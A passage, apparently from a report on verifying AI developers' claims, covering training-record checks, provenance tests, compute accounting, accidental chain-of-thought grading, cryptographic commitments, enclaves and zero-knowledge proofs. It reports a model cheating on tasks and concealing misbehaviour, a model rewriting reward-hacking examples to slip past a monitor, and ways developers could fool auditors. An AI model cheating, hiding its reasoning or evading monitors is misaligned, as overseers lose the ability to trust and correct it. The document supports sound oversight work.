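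The known forgeries mostly failed. Replacing a whole batch produced errors at least 10,000 times larger than the largest honest discrepancy in two of the three number formats that Suliman and colleagues tried, and 100 times larger in the least precise one. Replacing a single example in a batch of 100 was harder to detect, and in the least precise format the error was sometimes no larger than the noise. But if a run goes through its data several times, a forger would have to replace the example successfully each time, and the forgeries worked much less well at some stages of training than at others.

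A checker also has to decide how much error to allow. In one of the experiments, repeating a step gave discrepancies of about 10⁻⁸ on the same type of chip and up to 10⁻⁶ on a different type. A checker who allowed only 10⁻⁸ would reject an honest developer who had used a different type of chip, but a looser limit makes forgery easier. Suliman and colleagues eliminated the discrepancies by using the same hardware and software and switching off an automatic speed optimisation. An auditor who may want to repeat steps later should therefore ask the developer to keep the original software and some of the original chips.

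These results come from small models, the largest with 5.7 million parameters. A model with 70 billion is about 12,000 times as large and trains across thousands of chips, so somebody would have to measure the ordinary noise again at that scale. The check also needs the saved checkpoints and batches, so an auditor who has only the final weights cannot run it.

### Looking for training data in a model's answers

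Outsiders without training records often try to infer from a model's behaviour whether it trained on a particular text, a practice called membership inference. The usual method measures the probability the model assigns to each successive word. If these probabilities are unusually high, the tester concludes that the model trained on the text.

A positive test result is convincing evidence that a developer used a text only if the test would rarely give a positive result for a model trained without it. In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024), Zhang, Das and colleagues argue that nobody can establish this false-positive rate for a large commercial model. The proper control group would be many copies of the model, trained in the same way but without the text. Outsiders do not know the rest of the training data, and training even one such copy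 would cost too much.

Researchers have tried several substitutes for this control group. One is to run the test on articles published after the developer stopped collecting data, because the model cannot have been trained on them. But newer articles mention newer events, so the model may predict them less accurately than older articles even if it was trained on neither. Comparing articles from just before and just after the cut-off date reduces this problem, but doesn't show whether the model was trained on older texts. The developer may also have collected a given source months before the official cut-off date, or added some material after it.

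Another substitute is to compare a published text with unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues use a hypothetical example to show how this test can fail. Suppose J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random from a list, and could as easily have called him Leo Osborne. A developer removes every extract of the books from its training data. The model still assigns a much higher probability to "Harry Potter" than to "Leo Osborne" in the text of the novel, because it was trained on reviews, encyclopedia articles and fan pages about Harry Potter. The test would wrongly indicate that the developer had trained on the books. For the same reason, a model that can summarise a book may have been trained only on descriptions of it.

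Even a perfectly matched set of other texts would not give the false-positive rate for the disputed one. For example, a model might assign the disputed text a high probability after half of all possible training runs that left it out, but always assign the comparison texts a low probability. The false-positive rate estimated from the comparison texts would then be zero, while the true rate for the disputed text would be 50 per cent.

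Zhang and colleagues accept tests that use randomisation to create a control group. For example, a news site could add a random nine-digit number to the hidden code of each article. Nobody is likely to read or quote the number, so a model that never trained on the article is no more likely to rank it highly than any other number. If there are M possible numbers and the tester accuses the developer only when the true one is among the k the model rates most probable, the false-positive rate is at most k/M. Requiring the true number to be in the top 1 per cent keeps the rate at or below 1 per cent.

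They also accept watermarks that a publisher puts into its text before release, and long passages that the model reproduces word for word. All three methods can show that a developer used some data, but not that it left data out, since a model may train on a passage without memorising it. Random numbers and watermarks also have to be in place before the developer collects the data, so they can't be used on text that is already public.

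### Testing whether one model descends from another

Tests of a model's ancestry can avoid the control-group problem because developers usually shuffle their data before training, which provides the necessary randomisation. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) relies on this shuffling. Models memorise recent examples slightly better than earlier ones, so the order of the data leaves a faint trace in the weights.

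To check whether model B descends from model A, the tester proceeds as follows:

1. Take a random sample of passages from A's training data, and note when A's run read each one.
2. Measure how probable B finds each passage.
3. Optionally, subtract the same measurement for a third model known to be unrelated to A, since some passages are easier to predict for any model.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between these values and A's training order.

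If B is independent of A's run, every order was equally likely, and the correlation should differ from zero only by chance. The tester can therefore calculate an exact false-positive rate without training another model.

The correlations are typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many passages to distinguish them from chance. In a sample of n passages, chance alone typically produces a correlation of about 1/√n. This is 0.01 for 10,000 passages, so an observed correlation of 0.01 could easily be due to chance. With a million passages, the same correlation would be ten times the typical chance value of 0.001.

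Kuditipudi and colleagues tried the test on more than 40 models that others had made by further training Pythia and OLMo, two families of open models. The p-value was at most about 1 in 100 million in all but six cases. The three Pythia descendants with the weakest results had become much worse at predicting ordinary text, so further training had obscured their ancestry only by damaging them. The test also works through services that return text without probabilities.

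Tracing a piece of text is much harder when the tester cannot query the model that wrote it. One method needed several hundred thousand tokens, far more than most social media accounts would supply. Another needed only a few hundred, but the tester had to retrain copies of model A on reshuffled data, and most of the experiments used very small models.

An auditor who has both models' weights can compare them directly, but the size of the difference is a misleading measure of whether the models are related. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) examined 21 public models with the same design as Llama-7B, which descend from six separately trained ones. CodeLlama descends from Llama 2, yet its weights differ more from Llama 2's than those of two unrelated models do. The paper's tests, which convert comparisons of weights into p-values, reliably distinguished related pairs from unrelated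 ones.

Other tests need only the models' answers, and take unusually similar answers as evidence of common ancestry. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) acknowledges that this assumption can fail, because independently trained models may happen to answer alike and extensive further training can make a descendant unlike its parent. Kuditipudi and colleagues found cases in which unrelated models trained on similar data behaved more alike than a model and its descendant.

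*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that tries to control these errors by returning a list of possible relatives instead of a single yes or no. In an experiment with 50 candidates, two of which were true relatives, the list included both relatives 96 per cent of the time and averaged 2.1 names. The permitted failure rate was 5 per cent. An auditor still has to supply the candidates, so this kind of method cannot identify an unreleased model that is not among them.

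The test based on data order has the strongest guarantee against false accusations, but it depends on a record that the developer of model A controls. A company that wanted to hide a link between two of its models could supply a false order, and the test would then show no link. The auditor can guard against this by first running the test on model A itself. If the supplied order is genuine, A should show a clear correlation with it.

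A positive result shows that B depends on A's training run in some way, but not what data the developer used afterwards, what it rewarded or how many versions it tried.

### What fully open records make checkable

Kuditipudi and colleagues could run these experiments because the developers of Pythia and OLMo publish much more than weights. OLMo comes from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, which also releases the training data, the code and checkpoints from many points in the run. With these, an outsider can check several claims that would otherwise depend on the developer's word:

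- To learn whether the published training data include a text, anyone can search them. Membership inference becomes unnecessary.
- To check part of the run, anyone with suitable computers can start from one checkpoint, train on the recorded batches and compare the result with the next checkpoint.
- To see how much the order of the data matters, researchers can compare published versions of OLMo 2 whose final phase used the same 50 billion tokens in three different orders.
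- To check whether another model descends from OLMo, they can use the recorded order.

Open records can also reveal mistakes in a model's documentation. The name and documentation of pythia-2.8b-deduped imply that it trained on the dataset with duplicate documents removed. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that the model's memory followed the order of the data in the version with duplicates, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰. Researchers commonly use this model to study how training works, and some may have drawn conclusions from the wrong data. Publishing records makes such errors discoverable but does not ensure that anyone looks for them, and this one remained until somebody ran a suitable test.

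Using the records can also take specialist help. Kuditipudi and colleagues thank two people for helping them reconstruct OLMo's training data.

Most companies will not publish this much, because their data may be commercially valuable or expose them to copyright claims. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could instead disclose the order of only part of its data, such as the Wikipedia articles. A random part of a shuffled dataset is itself shuffled, so the guarantee against false positives still holds.

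### Checking the amount of computing

An auditor can check the computing a developer reports with simple arithmetic. Training a standard language model takes about 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Each token takes about two operations per parameter to calculate the model's prediction and about four more to work out how to change the weights.

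Suppose a developer says that it trained a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The run should have taken

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

The developer also says that it used 16,000 chips, each with a maximum speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and that they averaged 40 per cent of that speed. Together they did 6.4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, so the run should have lasted about 984,000 seconds (11.4 days) and used about 4.4 million chip-hours.

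The auditor can count the parameters in the weights, but has to get the number of tokens from the data records. The chip-hours come from the cluster's job records or, if the developer rented the chips, directly from the cloud provider. The developer's account is plausible if these figures agree, but something in it is wrong if, for example, the cluster was busy for only four days and the run it describes would have taken longer.

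Smaller discrepancies are harder to interpret. If the records show 14 days instead of 11.4, the chips may have averaged 33 per cent of their maximum speed instead of 40. But if they did average 40 per cent, the extra time was enough for another 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations, which could train a model with 7 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens twice. An auditor who accepts any efficiency between 33 and 40 per cent as normal could therefore overlook a smaller training run. Logs of the speed the chips achieved would narrow the range.

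Exact agreement would not rule out another run either, because the developer may have trained a second model on a different cluster. It also would not show which data the developer used, because a token of text about hazardous biology takes as much computing as a token of poetry. The formula covers only training on existing text. Later training in which the model generates many attempts at a task needs a separate calculation, and at some companies it now takes a great deal of computing.

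### Summaries and assurances from developers

Outsiders learn most of what they know about training from summaries. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on, and the European Commission issued a template for it in July 2025. In the template, companies give the approximate amount of data, list the main public datasets, and describe licensed, user-provided and synthetic data. They also list the top 10 per cent of the domains they collected web text from, ranked by the amount of content taken, though smaller companies may list fewer.

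A copyright holder who finds a large website on the summary's list of domains has good evidence that the company collected material from it, because the company disclosed this in a legally required document. A small website's absence is little evidence that the company did not use it, since 90 per cent of the domains need not be listed. The summary does not list individual works, so a writer cannot learn from it whether the company used a particular book. It was designed to describe content, and it leaves out what later training rewarded.

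System cards are often vaguer. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 Thinking states that the model trained on public information and on material from partners, users and human trainers, and that the company applied "rigorous filtering". The card for the earlier GPT-5 has the same sentence about filtering. An auditor could not use these descriptions to tell the two models' training apart, and could hardly prove either description false.

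Evaluators can ask more specific questions. When METR assessed in 2025 whether GPT-5 posed a risk of catastrophic loss of control, it sent OpenAI a list of questions whose answers might affect the result. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers to this "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading.

According to METR's November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI asserted that nobody had artificially suppressed the model's relevant abilities, that there had been no direct training pressure to hide misaligned reasoning, and that the abilities METR measured were in line with the growth in effective training compute. METR states that it assumed these assertions were true and did not verify them independently.

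METR could partly test some of OpenAI's statements. The model succeeded half the time on software tasks that take a person about 2 hours and 42 minutes. For GPT-5, the equivalent task length was 2 hours and 17 minutes. This fits OpenAI's statement that there had been no unusual jump. METR also examined 81 transcripts that included the model's reasoning and found no sign that the model was deliberately underperforming.

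The transcripts are much weaker evidence about how OpenAI trained the model's reasoning. If training had taught the model not to write down certain thoughts, the transcripts would not contain them. The scoring code and its inputs would settle the question, but METR did not have them.

Evaluators still rely on such answers. METR (2026) received updated answers to an earlier questionnaire for its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. It found that the model often cheated on tasks and sometimes concealed misbehaviour, but was reassured that these faults were easy to see. If future models showed far fewer of them, METR would worry that the models had learned to evade monitoring. It added that an ordinary pre-release evaluation cannot rule this out, because that requires "deep access to internal systems".

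### Training errors that outsiders could not see

A developer's sincere assurance about training can also be wrong. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores each attempt, and the scores determine how training changes the weights. AI companies often try to hide the chain of thought from the scorer, because scoring it can make it a less reliable guide to what the model is doing.

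In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a risk report on Claude Mythos Preview that a technical error had given the scoring code access to the chain of thought in about 8 per cent of the model's reinforcement learning episodes. These episodes involved operating a computer's graphical interface, office work, and some science and engineering tasks. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic was uncertain how much the error had changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but thought it plausible that the model had become somewhat better at reasoning without showing its thoughts or at keeping secrets.

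Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* ("CoT" stands for chain of thought) notes that Anthropic had already reported a separate error of this kind in Opus 4.6's training, which affected less than 0.01 per cent of the samples, mostly near the end of the run. Redwood Research praises Anthropic for disclosing the errors and adds that the company's argument for the model's safety did not rely much on the chain of thought.

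The same article praises OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning free of such pressure, and cites how openly the models described their intention to misbehave. OpenAI then disclosed that it had made a similar mistake. It had scanned its earlier runs with a program it built to detect this kind of training, and found that some of the models that scored attempts could read the chain of thought. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected scorer had handled 1.5 per cent of the attempts. Experts who had studied the models' written reasoning had not discovered this, and OpenAI learned of it only from the training records.

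OpenAI also investigated whether the error had done any harm. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the company found that seeing the chain of thought made no easily measurable difference to the scores. A measure of how well people could monitor the models' reasoning stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found that this measure was unaffected. Repeating the training provides the control group that outsiders lack in membership inference, but OpenAI did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

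Buck Shlegeris and colleagues at Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI that serious harm was unlikely.

The evidence removed about 80 per cent of the extra concern that the error had caused them. The remaining concern was about harms too small for OpenAI's measurements to detect. For example, the model might have mentioned a dangerous goal in one in every thousand affected attempts and lost points each time. That would be only 15 in every million attempts in the whole run, but the run may have been large enough for this to teach the model not to mention such goals.

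Outsiders cannot work out whether it was enough, because OpenAI treats the scale of its reinforcement learning as a commercial secret. Redwood Research therefore judges the case very reasonable if the facts OpenAI hasn't disclosed support its conclusion, but "absolutely not convincing" if a reader assumes that the company selected facts to reassure people.

An auditor could not have identified the error even from a visible change in a model's reasoning, because unusually bland reasoning can have several causes. Redwood Research thinks that Anthropic's models write down less of their reasoning than OpenAI's, but doubts that the accidental scoring is the main cause. Rewarding tidy final answers can also make the reasoning tidier, and a new model trained on an older model's outputs can pick up the older model's habits.

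Monitoring during training gives the developer better evidence, especially if the developer also measures what the monitor misses. Anthropic tested part of its monitoring on known examples of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task properly. The monitoring detected about 90 per cent of the examples clearly enough for them to be treated as a severe issue. When Mythos Preview could rewrite the examples repeatedly and read the monitor's reasoning, about 40 per cent of them fell below that level. An auditor who receives only a summary of the monitoring should ask for these figures.

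Common errors are easy to find in the original records. Redwood Research suggests reading 100 random examples of the exact input that the scoring program received. If 8 per cent of the inputs wrongly included the chain of thought, the chance of seeing at least one would be 99.98 per cent. The earlier fault in Opus 4.6 affected less than 0.01 per cent of samples, so the chance of finding it this way would be below 1 per cent. A reader would need about 30,000 examples for a 95 per cent chance.

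Redwood Research therefore also proposes an automatic test, in which a program changes only the chain of thought in many recorded attempts and checks whether the score changes. Redwood suggests paying special attention to the end of training, where a few samples may have a large effect. Either check works only if the developer saves the exact scoring inputs, so an auditor should ask for this before the run begins.

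## Technical methods for tying a copy to its original

If a developer saves the exact scoring inputs from a training run and hands them over a year later, the auditor still has to establish that nobody has changed them. Cryptography can show this, and together with secure hardware it can also show that a test score or an answer came from a particular set of weights. Each method first fixes a record so that any later change is detectable, then links a copy or a result to that record.

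### Hash commitments

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number called a hash, typically 256 bits long. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing even one character gives a different one. If the function is sound, there is no known practical way to find two files with the same hash. A company can therefore commit to a file by publishing its hash. When the company later supplies the file, the auditor calculates its hash and compares it with the published one. If they match, the file is the one the company had when it published the hash.

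The hash does not reveal the contents of a long, unpredictable file such as a model's weights, but it can reveal those of a short one such as a test result, because anyone can hash "pass" and "fail" and see which matches. Companies prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before hashing it.

An auditor often needs only a few entries from a large file. The company can build a Merkle tree by hashing each entry, then hashing those hashes in pairs until one hash, the root, is left. To check one entry among about a million, the auditor needs only the entry, 20 other hashes and the root, so the company can keep the other entries private.

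### Signed, append-only logs

A log keeps growing, so a single hash of the whole file is soon out of date. In an append-only log, the software includes the previous entry's hash in each new entry, so the latest hash depends on every earlier entry. The company signs the latest hash with a private key and sends it to the auditor regularly, for example every night. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

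Suppose the log records that an AI agent paid a supplier £5,000 on 1 April, and an engineer changes the amount to £500 on 20 April. Every hash from 1 April onwards changes, so the log no longer matches the hashes that the auditor received before 20 April. If nobody outside the company had kept those hashes, the engineer could have recalculated the whole chain and signed it again.

An auditor cannot tell from the log whether the agent recorded the right amount in the first place, or whether it recorded every payment. The false entries that METR found in about 7 per cent of the Hugging Face transcripts would have had valid hashes. A company could also keep two logs and show one to the auditor and the other to its customers. The auditor and customers could discover this by comparing the signed hashes they received, but they could not discover a second log that nobody outside the company has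 seen.

### Committing before anyone knows what the audit will cover

A hash is of little use if the company publishes it too late. Suppose a company promised to use an approved model for all its answers in March, but used a cheaper one for 2 per cent of them. If the auditor announces which 150 answers it will check before the company publishes its hash, staff can regenerate those 150 with the approved model and publish a hash of the altered file, which will match when the auditor checks it. If the company had to publish a hash each night, before the auditor drew a sample, it could not know which answers would be checked.

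The company must not control which entries are sampled either. Some schemes calculate the sample from the commitment, so that no auditor has to be present. The company can then change an irrelevant detail and commit again until the sample misses the false entries. If 2 per cent of entries are false and 150 are checked, each attempt has a 4.8 per cent chance of missing every false entry, and 20 attempts have a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one such sample.

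*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a design for checking the answers of commercial models, uses a larger sample to compensate for repeated attempts by the provider. It allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts by running 105 checks of each of three kinds, whereas about 40 of each would give the same protection against a single attempt.

It may also be better for someone other than the company to write the record. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes network taps, devices that copy the traffic between machines, as the normal way to capture evidence. Evaluators would later draw random samples from the committed records and examine them in an environment with no outside connection. The company would find it harder to leave an undisclosed model out of the record if that model's traffic passed through a tap.

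### Re-executing a random sample

A commitment fixes what the company recorded, and re-execution tests whether the recorded computation gives the recorded result. For this test, the auditor needs the committed weights, prompts, settings and answers, and reruns a random sample of the entries.

If 2 per cent of the entries are false and every check is reliable, the chance that 150 checks catch at least one is

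1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 95 per cent.

If each check detects a false entry only 80 per cent of the time, the chance falls to 91 per cent. The rate of false entries matters much more. If only one entry in 1,000 is false, 150 reliable checks have just a 14 per cent chance of catching one, and the auditor needs about 3,000 checks for a 95 per cent chance. Re-execution therefore works well for detecting a company that routinely substitutes a cheaper model, but it is unlikely to find a single forged answer.

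Honest runs of the same computation can also give different results. A calculator that rounds every result to three significant figures gives 1,000 if it adds 4 to 1,000 and then adds another 4, but 1,010 if it adds the two 4s first. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, notes that a language model's results similarly change with the order of additions, and even with how many requests the server handles together. If exact comparison wrongly rejected 1 per cent of honest entries, 150 checks of honest entries would have a 78 per cent chance of raising at least one false alarm.

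The auditor can accept small differences, as the statistical identity tests do, but a dishonest company can then hide small deviations within that allowance. Checking the computation in pieces lets the auditor set a smaller allowance. Song recalculates each sampled piece from the inputs that the serving software recorded for it, so rounding errors do not build up from one piece to the next. In trials on five models, this method rejected none of 1.85 million honestly computed blocks of matrix calculations.

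Checking a run by sampling parts of it is also fast. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that commits to all the intermediate values of a run of Llama 2 7B in 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals the values along a sampled path through the model. Checking those values takes about 12 milliseconds. A full cryptographic proof for the same model took 388 seconds to produce, but it covered the whole computation.

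### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory and keeps out even the machine's owner. The computer's chip contains a secret key that nobody should be able to extract. It uses the key to sign an attestation, a statement that lists the hashes of the software the enclave loaded.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use enclaves to test a model when the developer will not share its weights and the auditor will not share its questions:

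1. An enclave starts from published software, and both parties check its attestation.
2. The developer sends the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends the encrypted test code and questions.
3. The enclave hashes what it received, runs the test, and signs a statement that links the hashes to the score. The statement goes into a public log.
4. When somebody later uses the model, another enclave checks that its weights have the same hash. It then signs a statement linking the model, the prompt, the answer and the score.

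The last step shows whether the examined model is the deployed one, at least for people whose requests go through an enclave. It also catches honest mistakes, such as deploying the wrong version.

The prototype ran a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. On three benchmarks with 500 prompts each, it produced 1.84 tokens a second, against 202 for a 16-bit version on an ordinary graphics processor (GPU). It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the GPU's $0.12. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times compares an ordinary central processor with the GPU and excludes the enclave's cost. Most of the overhead comes from not using a GPU, and Schnabl and colleagues expect that a GPU enclave could reduce the overhead to about five times.

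Everyone has to trust the hardware's maker, in this case Amazon, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack enclaves. An auditor could repeat the test on several makers' hardware, so that a flaw in one would not be enough to fake the result. But the weights would then be in several enclaves, and a flaw in any of them could leak the model.

A developer can have an enclave compress a model and attest that the small version came from the large one, so that the audit can use the small version instead. The attestation proves the small model's origin but not that the two behave alike. In the prototype, the compressed model answered 51.4 per cent of a set of general-knowledge questions correctly and the 16-bit version answered 58.9 per cent, partly because the two also had different limits on input length. Users also have to trust that the auditor chose a good test, because the test code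 and questions stay secret.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a company show that a result follows from the weights it committed to, without revealing those weights. The company's software takes the weights, the prompt and the answer and produces a proof file, which anyone can check against the published commitment. The guarantee depends on cryptographic assumptions, so nobody has to trust a chip maker.

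The prover first turns the model's computation into equations between whole numbers. Most of a language model's computation is matrix multiplication, and each entry in the resulting matrix is a long sum. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the sumcheck protocol, which many systems use to check such sums without adding up every term. Suppose the prover claims that 4,096 terms add up to v. Since 4,096 is 2¹², twelve binary digits are enough to label each term.

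1. The prover sends a formula g(t). If it is honest, g(0) is the sum of the terms whose first digit is 0, and g(1) is the sum of the rest.
2. The checker confirms that g(0) + g(1) = v and replies with a random number r.
3. They repeat the process for the next digit, with g(r) as the new total to justify.

After 12 rounds, the checker compares the one remaining value with the commitment. A prover that starts with a false total has to send a false formula. For a matrix product the formulas are quadratic, and two different quadratics agree at no more than two points, so the prover escapes detection in a given round only if r happens to be one of those points. In Solberg's system, r comes from about 2¹²⁴ possible numbers. In practice the prover derives r by hashing its own messages, so the checker doesn't have to send it. Other techniques handle operations besides addition and multiplication,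 and hide the weights.

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies such proofs to test results. The developer publishes the hash of its weights and a proof for each answer in a test, and anyone can check the proofs and calculate the score. A user who later doubts an answer from the model can challenge the developer to prove that it came from weights with the same hash. The developer can answer users immediately and prove the answers later, and random challenges reduce the number of proofs needed. But South and colleagues needed 46 minutes to prove the computation of a single token by a language model with only 250,000 parameters.

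Provers have improved a lot since then. Xia and colleagues list zkLLM, a 2024 system that handled a model with 13 billion parameters. Two much faster systems, FlashProve and Solberg's Sable, appeared in November 2026. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve as a way for users to check that nobody has substituted another model.

| System | Largest language model tested | Reported cost of proving | Main restriction |
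|---|---|---|---|
| ezkl (2024) | 250,000 parameters | 46 minutes per token | Too slow for modern language models |
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion | 13 minutes for 2,048 tokens | Proves one pass through the model, not a whole generated reply |
| FlashProve (2026) | 400 billion, of which about 17 billion are active per token | About 110 tokens a second on one GPU, or 72 to 94 times the GPU time of ordinary processing | Inputs and replies of up to 1,024 tokens in total, with no random choice of words |
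| Sable (2026) | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens, or 41 to 50 times as long as running the model | Does not hide the weights |

These figures come from different hardware and security settings, so they give only a rough comparison.

A FlashProve proof takes about 17 seconds to check, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). The commitment takes about 39 minutes to prepare and covers some 16 million requests. Anthropic proved the protocol's security in the proof-checking language Lean, but does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) adds that the proofs hide the weights but not the model's architecture. Solberg notes that a proof under the default settings checks only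 one token, so an auditor who wants evidence about a whole reply must request the optional check of every token.

Both systems also prove the behaviour of a converted copy. The copy uses whole-number arithmetic instead of the model's usual arithmetic, which makes its results exactly repeatable. On two sets of text, the most likely token in FlashProve's version differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8 and 9.4 per cent of positions. Even at the lower rate, a 100-token reply would match in full less than once in 1,000 times if the differences were independent. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that none of 192 replies from ordinary inference matched the whole-number version's first choice at every position. An honest company that served the ordinary model could not have proved those replies under the strict rule. So the company has to serve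 the whole-number version, and the auditor has to test that version.

Sable may reduce a model's quality only slightly. Its versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. But Sable would leak a closed model's weights after about 20,000 proofs, so at present it suits models whose weights are already public.

Song's design is separate from Anthropic's, despite its name. It leaves the served model unchanged and proves only random pieces of the computation, but its guarantee is much looser. At the default setting, a provider could skip just under half the computation for every answer and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth of the computation takes 2,073 samples per answer instead of 315, and about 6.6 times as much proving work. The proof also shows only that the provider has a valid record of the computation, not which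 machine produced it or when.

*AViD Workshop 2026* reports that proving which version of a model is running appears feasible with current methods. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) still describes provers for language models as "early-stage infrastructure", which fits their cost of 40 to 90 times that of ordinary use. An auditor can more easily afford proofs for a few thousand test answers than a company can for every reply.

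### Proof-of-learning and proof-of-training-data

For claims about training, the company commits to a record that *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) calls a training transcript. It contains the run's settings, the data in the order the run used them, and a series of checkpoints. Repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original, so in proof-of-learning the auditor repeats the training only from selected checkpoints to the ones that follow, and measures how far each result is from the recorded checkpoint.

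Training transcripts were originally meant to show who had trained a model, on the assumption that forging one would take at least as much computation as real training. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) reports that researchers soon found ways to forge them with little computation. The early schemes gave the developer too much freedom to choose the starting weights and the data.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) removes much of a developer's freedom to choose the starting weights and data order. Its scheme, proof-of-training-data, hashes every item in the dataset and combines the hashes into a seed that determines both. Changing one character in one document produces a different seed and an unrelated order, so the developer cannot fit a false dataset to checkpoints it already has. The developer can still include a short random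 number in the seed so that it can run several experiments on the same data.

The auditor then makes two kinds of check. The first, like the ancestry test based on data order, relies on a model remembering recent training data better than older data. At each checkpoint, the auditor tests whether the model's memory is strongest for the data that the transcript lists immediately before that checkpoint. With 1 per cent of the data, this takes about 1.3 per cent of the original training computation. The check can expose invented checkpoints, as well as data that the developer claimed to use but skipped.

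The first check cannot expose extra data, because the auditor does not know what to test for. In the second check, the auditor retrains a segment and divides the distance between the retrained and recorded checkpoints by the distance the weights moved during that segment. If the weights moved a distance of 10 and the two checkpoints are 0.1 apart, the error is 1 per cent. The auditor then compares this error with the variation between honest repetitions on the same hardware.

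Choi and colleagues ran their main experiments on a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, dividing its training into 18 segments. Adding 5 per cent of undisclosed computer code to one segment changed the weights enough for retraining to detect it. But retraining one segment takes about 5.6 per cent of the full run's computation, and a developer that added a modest amount of data to only a few segments could escape detection. The method would therefore miss a few copyrighted books or a planted backdoor. It also does not cover reinforcement learning, because the data do not exist when the developer would have to commit to them. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* adds that the defences were tested only against one attack at a time, and that nobody has shown how to scale them to the largest training runs.

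Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle replace retraining. Xia and colleagues report that proving one step of a low-compute form of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, roughly 1,000 times as long as the step itself. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) is faster, taking 16 to 131 seconds per test on models of up to 13 billion parameters. Although it is called a "proof of training", it certifies how well a finished checkpoint performs on inputs the auditor chooses, so it provides no evidence of how the developer produced the checkpoint.

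### What lies outside the commitment

A report that "the company's model" passed a test can be misleading even if every check succeeds, because the company may also use a model that was never checked. For example, a company could commit to one model, have an enclave test it, and attach a valid proof to every answer it sells, while its own engineers use a second, more capable model that nobody outside the company knows about.

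These methods can prove that a copy or result derives from a committed original, but not that the original was truthful, complete or the only one. The auditor needs evidence the company does not control to establish those things, such as network taps, a cloud provider's records of chip use, or a bank statement. This is partly why Brundage and colleagues think it is not yet feasible to reach their highest assurance level, at which an auditor could rule out serious deception.

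| Method | What it proves | What it does not prove | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash commitment | The file is the one the company committed to | That its contents are true, or that no other file exists | Ready; cheap and standard |
| Signed, append-only log | Nobody has changed or removed entries since an outsider received the hash | That entries were true when written, or that the software recorded every event | Ready, if an outsider keeps the hashes |
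| Re-execution of a random sample | False results are probably rare among the committed entries | That every entry is correct, or that the record includes every run | Usable now with access to the weights and comparable hardware |
| Trusted hardware | Stated code ran on stated weights, if the hardware is sound | That the test was good, or that all users get the tested model | Prototype for audits, tested on an 8-billion-parameter model |
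| Zero-knowledge proof | A result follows from the committed weights | That the company serves only this model, or that ordinary arithmetic would give the same answer | Research prototypes, for models of up to 400 billion parameters |
| Proof-of-learning and proof-of-training-data | The checkpoints are consistent with the declared data and settings | That there were no small additions of data and no other runs | Experimental; not proven secure or tested at frontier scale |

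## How auditors should qualify their opinions

Even after matching every hash and reconciling every log, an auditor will usually have to sign an opinion with some evidence missing. After the same work, an auditor could write "we found no problems" or "the system has no problems", but a board that reads the second may release a product it would otherwise have held back. Financial auditors have rules for wording an opinion when evidence is missing, and AI auditors can borrow most of them.

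### Limited and reasonable assurance

An assurance level is the degree of confidence readers may place in an auditor's conclusion. Auditors in other industries mostly offer two levels. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to state the conclusion outright, for example that a company followed its filtering policy. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, often mainly interviews and a search for unusual figures, and says only that they found nothing to suggest the company had broken the policy.

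*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets the rules for auditing very large online platforms and search engines under the EU's Digital Services Act. It defines reasonable assurance as "high but not absolute", and requires auditors to assess three risks before they start. Inherent risk is the chance that something goes wrong, given the nature of the service. Control risk is the chance that the company's own checks miss it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor misses it too.

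Financial auditors traditionally multiply the three. Suppose half of all comparable services develop a serious fault, the company's checks miss 40 per cent of such faults, and the auditor misses 25 per cent of those that remain. The chance that a fault exists and nobody finds it is

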